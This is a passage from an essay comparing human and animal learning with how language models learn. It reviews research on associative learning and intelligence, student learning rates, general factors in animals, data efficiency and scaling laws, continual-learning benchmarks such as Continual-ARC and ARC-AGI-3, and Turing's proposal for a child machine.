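Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009), in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, used tasks of this kind. Earlier studies had shown that people with faster processing and better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tend to have a higher *g*, the factor common to many mental tests. Kaufman and colleagues found that among people equal in both, those who learn pairs better still tend to have a higher *g*. This is the best evidence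 in people for a link between learning and intelligence.

The correlation between learning and intelligence doesn't hold for every kind of association. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) review the human research in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. When children had to learn only which picture brought a reward, their success was unrelated to their IQ. The correlation appears with word pairs, and some studies find that it is stronger with three responses per word. One plausible reason is that people remember word pairs by inventing connections, such as imagining a cat asleep in a pie to remember "cat" and "pie", and people who reason well may be better at this. The correlation would then exist partly because reasoning helps people learn, and not only because learning helps them reason. It also doesn't show that an intelligent person must be able to learn pairs,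 since Molaison could retain hardly any new facts and kept his IQ.

If reasoning explains the link between learning and intelligence, the link should disappear when people learn without trying to work anything out. Implicit learning is learning a pattern from practice without being aware of it. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit learning as an ability*, treated it as something that some people are better at than others. Several studies have found modest links between implicit learning and parts of intelligence, such as reasoning by analogy. But in many of the tasks, some people notice the pattern and use it deliberately, so they are reasoning too.

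Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, used a task that is harder to contaminate in this way. Circles fall down a screen towards four targets, and the player presses a key as each one arrives. Unknown to the player, the circles follow a repeating sequence of 12. The program adjusts the speed so that everyone gets about 80% right, and it measures learning by how much more accurate a player is on the practised sequence than on new ones. People who had memorised the sequence beforehand did no better, presumably because the game is too fast for deliberate recall to help.

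Han and colleagues could therefore give the same person a new sequence and measure their learning again, up to 12 times. As a group, people learned every sequence. But in each of four experiments, those who learned one sequence especially well did no better than others on the next. In the fourth, people also took tests of working memory and processing speed, and neither correlated with implicit learning. Han and colleagues suggest that practice reorganises the brain at about the same rate in everyone.

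However, their measure is a difference between two accuracies, so, like a gain score, it can give a reliable group average even when each person's score is mostly chance. This noise could hide small stable differences between people, though large ones should have shown up over 12 sequences.

### Does one help the other grow?

Even where learning and reasoning are correlated, neither has to be part of the other. According to the mutualism theory of intelligence, mental abilities correlate because they help one another develop. A child who knows more words can follow harder arguments, which in turn helps the child work out the meanings of more words. The abilities would become correlated even if no single general ability, called *g*, caused the correlation.

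To look for this process, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on associative learning and on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. They examined whether a child who did better than usual on one ability in one round did better than expected on the other in the next. They concluded that each ability strengthened the other.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, tested how much this conclusion depended on the choice of statistical model. They did not have the children's scores, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough for models of this kind. They fitted five models, and all matched the data extremely well. Ren and colleagues' model again suggested that learning improved later reasoning, but the effect of reasoning on later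 learning was no longer significant. A second standard model found no effect in either direction. Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the original model backwards in time, which should have reversed the sign of a genuine effect, but the sign did not change. A model in which neither ability affects the other fitted the data too.

So the children's scores neither support nor refute mutualism, because a model that allows learning and reasoning to help each other fits the scores as well as one that doesn't. An experiment that improved some children's associative learning and then tested their reasoning would give much better evidence than further models of the same correlations.

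### The astonishing regularity

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) measured learning speed on a much larger scale, using 27 sets of records from teaching software. The records covered about 7,000 students and 1.3 million answers in mathematics, science, languages and computing. Their model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate, and allows for some skills being harder than others. A typical student got 65% of answers right on the first try at a skill, and each further try raised the odds of a correct answer by about 9%.

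The table shows how many tries students needed to reach 80% correct. Each row compares a student at the 25th percentile on the named quality with one at the 75th percentile. Both students are typical in other respects.

| Quality | Student in the lower position | Student in the higher position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 13 tries | 4 tries |
| Learning rate | 8 tries | 7 tries |

Koedinger said in The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* that students are "making progress at the same rates." He and his colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunity. Colvin had argued in 1921 that a child who knows less than others after the same schooling must have learned less from it. Koedinger's results suggest instead that the child had less practice, perhaps outside school.

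"The same rates" slightly overstates the similarity. The average rate was 0.09 per try in the model's units, and the two students in the last row differed by 0.018, so the faster one learned roughly a fifth faster. If that advantage kept adding up, it would match the gap in starting knowledge after about 46 tries. This estimate is rough because improvement slows as people master a skill, but a small difference in speed could still produce a large difference in knowledge over years of school.

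The finding has held up in further data. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), who work for the company that makes the software, found the same pattern in over 15,000 students working on six topics in school mathematics, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course, reports that students' earlier preparation in mathematics was almost unrelated to how fast they learned, even on the most mathematical topics, though what they knew at the start varied widely.

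Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, reanalysed 26 of Koedinger's 27 datasets and found a problem with the estimate. Students made anywhere from a handful to several hundred tries, partly because the software moves them on once they have mastered a skill, but the model fits one straight line to each student's progress. If one student reaches 80% after five tries and another after ten, and both then stay at 80% for another hundred tries, a straight line through either record is almost flat. The two students therefore seem to have learned at nearly the same rate.

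Lee and colleagues fitted the model again, using only the first ten tries at each skill. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by 118% in the median dataset and rose in 18 of the 20 usable datasets. In all nine datasets of a separate analysis, students' learning rates differed more over short runs of practice than over long ones. Lee and colleagues say that the larger figures are not the true ones either, and that how much students differ remains open. The replications do not resolve this objection, because Simpson and colleagues used the same model on the same kind of record.

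None of this research included an intelligence test. Even if Koedinger is right, the research would show only that people who differ a great deal in what they know differ little in how fast they learn from well-designed practice with immediate feedback. Learning rates could differ much more when people work without a teacher and have to find out what to practise.

### Clever mice and birds

Researchers can give mice several tasks and test whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the others. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes the best-known attempt, from Louis Matzel's laboratory. In 2003 the researchers trained 56 mice on five tasks: learning that a signal meant a shock, learning to avoid a dangerous place, telling smells apart, and two tests of navigation. They chose a genetically varied strain because genetically identical animals would show few differences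 to analyse.

Scores on all five tasks correlated positively, and a single factor, which Matzel's group called "general learning ability", accounted for 38% of the variation. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports a figure of 41–42% in two later groups of 30 mice.

These percentages sound close to the 40–50% that psychologists usually report for people, but they aren't comparable without knowing how many tasks there were. If there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first factor, calculated by the usual method, accounts for

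(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the variation. With five completely unrelated tasks the formula gives 1/5, so the factor "explains" 20% even when there is nothing to explain. To reach 38%, the average correlation has to be about 0.23. In human tests with 11 parts, a factor that accounts for half the variation requires an average correlation of about 0.45. In practice the correlations are unequal, which means that the averages in the last column of the table are upper limits.

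| Animals | Number of scores | Variation the factor accounts for | If the tasks were unrelated | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory mice | 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Pigeons, without the reaction-time task | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.27 |
| Pheasants | 4 | 36% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Wild striped mice | 6 | 20% | 17% | 0.05 |

Poirier and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result more directly. They gathered 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks and found an average of about 0.19. For a set of five tasks, the formula converts that average to 35%, which is close to what many animal studies report. Animals do seem to have a general tendency, but it is much weaker than in people.

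The pigeons and pheasants suggest that little of general intelligence comes from learning associations. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons, though not every bird did every task. To measure associative learning, they trained the birds to match pictures of animals with pictures of food, which took from 8 to 35 sessions. The birds also had to remember a colour for a few seconds, adjust when the rewarded colour kept switching, and peck quickly at a target. When Flaim and Blaisdell analysed all four tasks together, the scores fell into two clusters. They found a factor on which every task scored positively only when they left out reaction time. Even then, the picture-matching task was weakly related to that factor (0.25 and 0.16 in two analyses), while adjusting to the switches was strongly related to it (0.83 and 0.81).

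van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019), in *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, analysed 111 young pheasants. The birds learned that food was under the green marker and not the blue one, and then the reverse. After that they did the same with yellow and pink. The four tasks were nearly identical, so a bird's speed on one should have been a very good guide to its speed on another if speed of learning were a stable trait. The correlation between learning green and learning yellow was only 0.06. Van Horik and colleagues still found a single factor, but they called it *a*, for associative learning, since they had tested nothing else.

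### What the factor shows

The same caution about names applies to Matzel's mice. According to *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, each mouse's score on a task was its rate of learning, so the general factor was bound to be a learning factor. It can't show that good learners are also good at other things. Later work gives some evidence that they are, since Flaim and Blaisdell report that mice with high scores also tend to have better working memory.

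A common factor in test scores can arise without a common mental ability. If some mice are ill or frightened, they will do badly on every task, and the scores will correlate. If the reward for every task is food, the hungriest animals may do best on all of them. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, adds that associative learning alone could produce the factor if every task relies on it.

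The choice of tasks also affects whether a study finds *g*. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* tested 31 birds on nine tasks and analysed all 84 ways of choosing six of them. Only 14 of these sets produced a significant single factor. This factor usually accounted for 28–35% of the variation, so a team that had chosen one of those 14 sets could have published what looked like an ordinary *g*.

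Like *g* in people, the factor describes differences within a group, not how versatile any one animal is, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. If Matzel's mice had been identical, the factor would have vanished, even if each mouse could do just as much.

### The ecological view

Many biologists doubt that animals have a general intelligence. On the ecological view, a mind is a set of specialised abilities, each evolved to solve a problem that the species regularly faces. A common example is Clark's nutcracker, a North American member of the crow family. It buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter, so it has to remember many places. In 1995 Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay that depend less on stored food. The nutcrackers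 were better at remembering locations on a screen but not at remembering colours.

General intelligence does not easily explain this, because a cleverer bird should have been better at both. Macphail also cannot easily explain it by poor eyesight or lack of interest in the apparatus, since the birds pecked at the same kind of screen for the same kind of reward. If the jays had been less hungry, they should have done worse with colours as well.

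There is also some evidence for the ecological view within a species. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and then recorded which ones survived the dry season. Scores on different tasks did not correlate significantly, and a general score did not predict survival. Mice lived longer if they quickly learned to push open a door to get back to their nest, or if they needed fewer attempts to find the way round a transparent barrier to food. Mice that were good at opening lids to get food died sooner, perhaps because they were bolder and took more risks.

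Rochais and colleagues take this as support for separate abilities. The lack of a general factor is fairly clear, but the links with survival are weaker evidence. The researchers tested many possible links, the significant ones only just passed the usual threshold, and the barrier result came from 31 mice.

The rival views make different predictions. If there is one general intelligence, animals that are good at one task should also be good at very different ones, and anything that improves general intelligence should improve performance on all of them. If minds are sets of specialised abilities, each ability should be strongest where a species' way of life demands it, and being good at one should be little help in predicting the others. If intelligence is the ability to learn, performance on learning tasks should be the best predictor of performance on the rest. Mutualism predicts that the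 correlations between abilities should grow during development, and that training one ability should eventually raise others.

Human test scores fit the first prediction well, and those of most animals fit it weakly. The nutcrackers fit the second. The results from Woodrow's experiment and the pigeons fit the third poorly, and those from word pairs fit it better. But differences between species and differences between individuals can have separate causes. Natural selection may have given every nutcracker an exceptional memory for places, while illness or poor feeding in the nest leaves some a little worse than others at everything.

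## How neural networks learn, and what they lack

Psychologists have to infer what a mouse has learned from its behavior. Engineers can compare every weight in a neural network before and after training, so they know when the network changed and by how much, even if they can rarely say what a particular change means. They can therefore describe quite exactly how a language model learns and how long the results last.

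### Training, context and notes

Training changes a model's weights, and every copy made afterwards has the change. Once the model can predict text, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to the same practice problem, a checking program marks them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

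This method can only strengthen what the model already gets right occasionally. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of being correct, a thousand attempts will include a success about 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will include a success about 0.1% of the time, so there will usually be nothing to reinforce. Patel thinks this is why AI companies pay so many experts to write worked examples. He found job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings.

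In-context learning changes no weights, so the shop manager's labelled complaints have no effect on the next conversation.

Some models work as agents, using software called a harness that lets them run programs and carry out long tasks. The harness can let a model save notes or small programs to a file and load them into later conversations without changing its weights. Developers can change the weights by training the model further after its release.

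Further training can make a network forget. The one-weight network learned to answer 3 to an input of 2 by settling on a weight of 1.5. Suppose it now trains only on a new example, with an input of 1 and a correct answer of 0.5. The weight moves to 0.5, which gives the correct answer to the new example, but the network now answers 1 to the old one. No single weight suits both examples. A large network usually has some setting of its weights that would suit both, but a program that trains it only on the new material does not search for that setting.

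| How the model learns | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The weights | As long as the model does |
| In-context learning | Only the input | Until the conversation ends |
| Saved notes | Files outside the network | As long as the harness keeps loading the right ones |
| Training after release | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |

If learning is a lasting change in what a system does or can do, both kinds of training count. Whether saved notes count depends on whether the system includes the files. Saving a note changes the files but leaves the network itself the same. Henry Molaison could have written down a new doctor's name and read it out the next morning, but nobody would have concluded from this that his memory had recovered.

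### The data gap

Patel begins his case against today's models with sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day over 18 years. That comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and predicts. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total and 200 trillion is a million times, so his figure of "close to a million fold" is towards the top of his range.

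Some of the extra data gives models breadth. A leading model can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history in a dozen languages, which no adult can do. It is fairer to compare the data that people and machines need to learn a single skill, such as driving. According to Patel, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years of life count as practice, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data to train their cars.

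Patel also thinks that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, not because they became better at learning from it. His evidence is that makers of open models catch up with the leaders within months. A rival can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but it can't copy training methods that way. This quick catch-up is weak evidence, since methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

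### Why a bigger network would not close it

A natural reply is that the brain is simply larger. It has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts a leading model at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models do learn more from the same data, so a network as big as a brain might learn as efficiently as a person. Patel's answer depends on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data. The best known comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022:

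error = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error from the network being too small and the error from having too little data. Adding weights reduces only the first of these two errors.

Patel's result follows from how developers divide computation between weights and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so 1% more weights takes as much extra compute as 1% more data. The division is best when both increases reduce the error equally. Since 1% more weights removes about 0.34% of the size error and 1% more data removes about 0.28% of the data error, the size error at the best division is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data error.

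If the network were infinitely large, the size error would disappear, and the data error could grow to 1.82 times its original value without increasing the total error. Because the data error is proportional to 1 / *D*^0.28, it reaches that level when the data falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A million-fold cut in data would multiply the data error by 1,000,000^0.28, or about 48, which is far more than extra weights could offset. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

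The arithmetic is right, so size alone would not close the gap, at least for networks trained this way. The formula describes networks that start from random weights and read each token once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that reading the same text up to four times works almost as well as reading the same amount of new text, but that is a small reduction compared with a factor of a million. The formula also comes from networks of ordinary size, and nobody can check it for an infinite one.

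A more important limitation is that the argument holds the error in predicting text constant, and people don't reach that error either. Someone who has read and heard 200 million words would predict the next word of a random web page much less accurately than a leading model does. So the argument shows that a person isn't just a very large language model with little training data. It doesn't show how much data a machine would need to become as intelligent as a person, because that may not require predicting web text so well.

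### What people bring to a new game

People already know a lot when they start to learn something, and some of the most striking comparisons between people and machines ignore this. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this prior knowledge matters, using a simple video game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids dangers. People finished the ordinary version in under two minutes. The experimenters then made versions that hid familiar cues. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Another used background textures to hide which surfaces a player could stand on or climb. Others made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way.

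Each change slowed people down considerably. When Dubey and colleagues hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, players needed more than 20 minutes. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. A curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller game, was mostly unaffected by the loss of recognisable objects and surfaces, since it had no prior knowledge of what things like ladders were for. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked similar.

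So most of what looked like fast learning in the ordinary game was old knowledge. This supports Chollet's insistence on discounting priors when measuring how efficiently a system learns, but it doesn't show where the priors came from. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. If the players learned such things in childhood, that experience already counts toward their lifetime total, as part of the 200 million words or of what they saw and did, and can't also be subtracted from it.

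Evolution is different, because a newborn benefits from what its ancestors learned without needing their experience. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network, much as Zador argued about the brain's wiring. He thinks evolution probably supplied good settings for the learning process and the goals that guide it, while the equivalent of weight training happens during life. Those settings could still save an enormous amount of data. The one-weight network, for example, learned quickly because someone had already decided that the answer was a multiple of the input.

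Another reply is that children take in sights, sounds and touch as well as words. Patel accepts that counting the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he points out that blind people and deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who use only sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential to intelligence. It is weaker evidence that children could do without sensory experience altogether, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and learns what its actions do.

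### Fast learning that does not last

Patel's best reply is that even if the trillions of tokens merely make up for the priors people get from evolution and childhood, those priors don't explain why each new skill takes so much work to teach a model. A person who has been through school can learn another programming language without help from a hundred professors, but a model that has finished its general training still needs hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill.

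The comparison is still uneven, because it sets all the ways a person can learn against the slowest way a model learns. A good model given the manual for a programming language it has never seen can often start writing programs within minutes. This is very efficient learning, but it is lost when the conversation ends. What a model learns in training lasts, but training needs a great many examples. Most models lack the combination of speed and retention that lets a programmer learn the language quickly from the same manual and still know it a month later.

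Patel accepts that this lack may not matter much commercially. Nobody would pay for a programming course that required students to read every public program on the internet, but a company can train a model this way once and then use it in billions of conversations. Herbert Simon made the same argument long ago for copying what one machine has learned. The lack is a problem for work whose details nobody could have collected in advance. Patel counts software engineering as such work, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

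### Puzzles that charge for help

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether models can keep what they learn after release. The learner worked on 25 of Chollet's ARC puzzles over 200 rounds. A puzzle would appear a few times, disappear for about 30 rounds and then return with a new grid, so the learner could reuse a remembered rule but not a memorised answer.

The learner started each round with no worked examples. It could request up to eight, or submit an answer and be told only whether it was right. Each example and each wrong answer added one penalty point, and the eighth wrong answer ended the round. A learner that requested three examples, made one mistake and then got the answer right would get 4 points, or 25% of the maximum of 16. A learner that never found the answer got all 16, however many examples it had requested, so failing never gave a lower penalty than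 asking for help. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a better version of ARC would measure how much feedback a solver uses, and this test is an attempt to build one.

After the 200 rounds, Lenton and colleagues stopped the learner from saving anything more to its memory and gave it two tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and one with 100 puzzles it had never seen. They compared its costs with those of an identical learner whose memory they erased before every round. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model.

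| What Qwen kept | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it had bought | 37% | −1% |
| One tested program per puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert instructions for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The harnesses partly explain why notes did so badly on familiar puzzles. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle. But its harness loaded only six notes into each conversation and chose them before receiving the puzzle, so the model got the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, test, save and reuse a program for each puzzle, its saving on familiar puzzles rose from 25% to 74%.

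No notes or saved programs helped measurably on unseen puzzles. The rules of the familiar and unseen puzzles share a set of 160 building blocks, so a learner that noticed the blocks and wrote them down would have had an advantage. Apparently the models recorded only how to solve particular puzzles.

To update the weights, Lenton and colleagues had GLM generate its own next action at each point in Qwen's attempts, then trained a small set of extra weights to imitate those actions. The number of unseen puzzles Qwen solved, out of 100, rose from 13–26 to 47–52. Before this training, Qwen had solved 31 without the harness, more than it had with it, so some of the improvement came from learning to use the harness. But the trained model also beat that 31, and the 22–33 that Qwen had solved with expert instructions inside the harness, so it had learned something about the puzzles too.

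The 29% saving therefore supports Sutton's complaint that a network which never changes is missing something important. It is less encouraging about networks that teach themselves, because a stronger model that was reading expert advice corrected Qwen's moves. Lenton and colleagues also tried updating the weights without a teacher, but did not succeed. They used small models on the easiest version of ARC, so larger models might make better use of their notes.

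### The best player and the best learner

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied leading models that could not change their weights but could build tools for themselves. In the main experiment, each model played 16 practice games of chess per round against a restricted version of Stockfish, a strong chess program. It then studied the games and revised its files, which held notes, strategies and working programs. The next round began with a blank conversation and the revised files. Each model made 20 such updates. Each round also included 12 test games that the model never got to study.

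One version of Claude Fable 5 began by writing its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After it left its king exposed in one game, it added a search for ways out of check. Later, after failing to win an endgame in which it was ahead, it made the engine spend more time on endgames. It kept each improvement for the games that followed.

Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the improvement in test scores for each $1,000 spent on a model's practice and revision. They calculate it only up to the point where the model has reached 90% of its estimated total gain, because its measured plasticity would otherwise keep falling as costs grew after it stopped improving. In chess, a win scores 100 and a draw 50.

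| Model | Chess score at the start | Chess score in the last rounds | Points per $1,000 in chess, Go and Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

Fable 5 finished as the best player, but GPT-5.6 Sol learned most efficiently. At these rates, 30 points of improvement would cost about $100 for Sol and about $530 for Fable 5. So the ability to perform a task can be separate from the ability to learn it in machines, much as Hebb thought it was in people, and a ranking by final score would not show which model learned most efficiently.

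Plasticity is a rough measure of learning, though. If Anthropic halved its prices, Fable 5's plasticity would double, even though the model would learn no differently. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by counting information instead of money, but it can't be computed. The ranking also depends on the game. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while that of Claude Opus 5.5, which did not take part in the board games, rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

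It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from experience. Fable 5 must have learned how chess engines work during training, and practice mostly showed where its own engine was weak. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their models with ones that spent the same money thinking about their files without feedback from games.

Models do not always use the tools and notes they save. GPT-5.6 Luna did not use them on about 98% of the chess moves where they were relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not on about 87%. The models that improved most used theirs nearly every time. This link between use and improvement is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the failures in Continual-ARC, where the right note often existed but never reached the model.

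These gains do not necessarily conflict with Lenton and colleagues' finding that notes did not help with unseen puzzles. The test games in *Agent Plasticity* were new games of chess against the same kind of opponent, so they resembled familiar puzzles with new grids. Gains were generally smaller or less consistent against stronger opponents. Neither experiment showed that what a model had saved from one game made it better at a different game.

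### Games that do not explain themselves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games that come without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. The player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success, and 100% means completing every level with no more actions than the human benchmark.

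People can solve all the games. The best official score by a leading model was 0.51% in March, 7.78% in early July and 30.16% by the end of the month. It then rose to nearly 100% within six weeks. ARC Prize's official table, *Results*, lists 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the strongest GPT-6 model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about 52% fewer. The comparison slightly favors people because it leaves out anyone who gave up on a level. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even once the models could win, and now says it was wrong.

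That is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only learn slowly. Within a game, Astra learned from less experience than a typical person. It also started with vast knowledge from training, and the number of actions doesn't show how much of its skill came from that knowledge. A supporter of Chollet's definition could accept the scores and still say that nobody has measured Astra's intelligence, since its prior knowledge is hardly comparable to a human player's. But this defence weakens Chollet's original reason for using such games, which was that they rely only on core knowledge that both people and machines could be expected to have.

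The scores also depend on what the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative, the provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

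OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels with the same weights. What a model learns and holds in its context is therefore much better than what it writes down, though the notes can be very good. Astra invented a shorthand for them, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

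Zeng and colleagues got a similar jump with a harness that makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan before acting. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached about 99% on the public games in July, although they reran the worst games with the second model and kept the better score. This is model-based learning, like the rat working out where the cheese is, and it supports the view that learning without reasoning is not enough. The ability to reason was already in the weights, and the harness got the model to use it.

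None of this requires a model to remember one game when it plays the next. A November 2025 essay, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argued that systems with fixed weights fail when this is required. Its example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which played at the level of the top human players. Some of those players suspected that its results levelled off because there were so few of them that they met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. A program with fixed weights might win a best-of-five match in an afternoon, but over a hundred games in a month, only the person would adapt.

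The argument is sound for a program that keeps nothing between games, but a program with fixed weights can now keep something. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports results from EBR-bench, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and they improved almost as much as people did. Ten games is far short of a month of competition, but the essay's author would have expected almost no improvement.

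### Proofs without further learning

The same essay asked why language models had produced trillions of tokens but not one correct new idea in any academic field. The question was out of date within a year, because by July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if cutting any single link would not disconnect a network, some collection of loops in it covers every link exactly twice.

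In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

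The originality of the Navier–Stokes method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. But even if people suggested the approach, a collection of memorised text could not have made it work. These proofs are the best evidence for the competence view. Chen and colleagues had ranked revolutionary discoveries as the highest level of evidence for general intelligence, and models reached that level without first closing the data gap that Patel describes.

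Agents like these usually run on frozen weights. If OpenAI's did, they produced the proof by reasoning over their input, including what they passed to one another, and no network learned anything lasting during the 88 hours. That would show that a system can do work of the highest quality without continuing to change its weights.

Mathematics may be the field where this matters least. The rules of logic stay the same, the whole problem fits in the input, and a proof checker can easily check any number of attempts. A new employee has none of these advantages. Clients' wishes are unwritten and change over time, and each mistake may lose a client. Continual-ARC is a crude model of that kind of work because it penalizes every mistake, and frozen models saved little there unless someone told them exactly what to keep.

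Even in mathematics, a frozen model gains less from its work than a person does. A mathematician who has spent years on a proof gets better at the next problem, but a frozen model that has just proved a theorem starts its next conversation with the same abilities as before, unless someone gives it the proof to read. Its developers can train a later model on the proof, and that model may well be better at fluid mechanics. The improvement would then have happened across a succession of models, much as a chick's ability to look behind a screen developed over generations of birds.

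## What the name "artificial intelligence" was meant to cover

The plan of building a machine that can learn and then teaching it is slightly older than the name "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) proposed the plan in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that also introduced the Turing test.

### Turing's child machine

Turing guessed that a program that could pass his test might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, if they never threw any work away. He wanted a quicker way. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could simulate a child's mind instead and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would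 make it easy to program.

Turing thought the first child machine would probably learn poorly. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought his method would be faster, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

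Turing had taught one simple machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he thought they could be only part of a machine's education. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment gives the pupil the answer to at most one yes-or-no question. Identifying one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 such answers, so a pupil who had to discover a 1,000-letter poem this way would need about 4,700, or fewer if it could guess from context. Turing remarked that a child who got a blow for every "no" would end up very sore. The teacher therefore also needs a language in which to give the pupil facts and orders.

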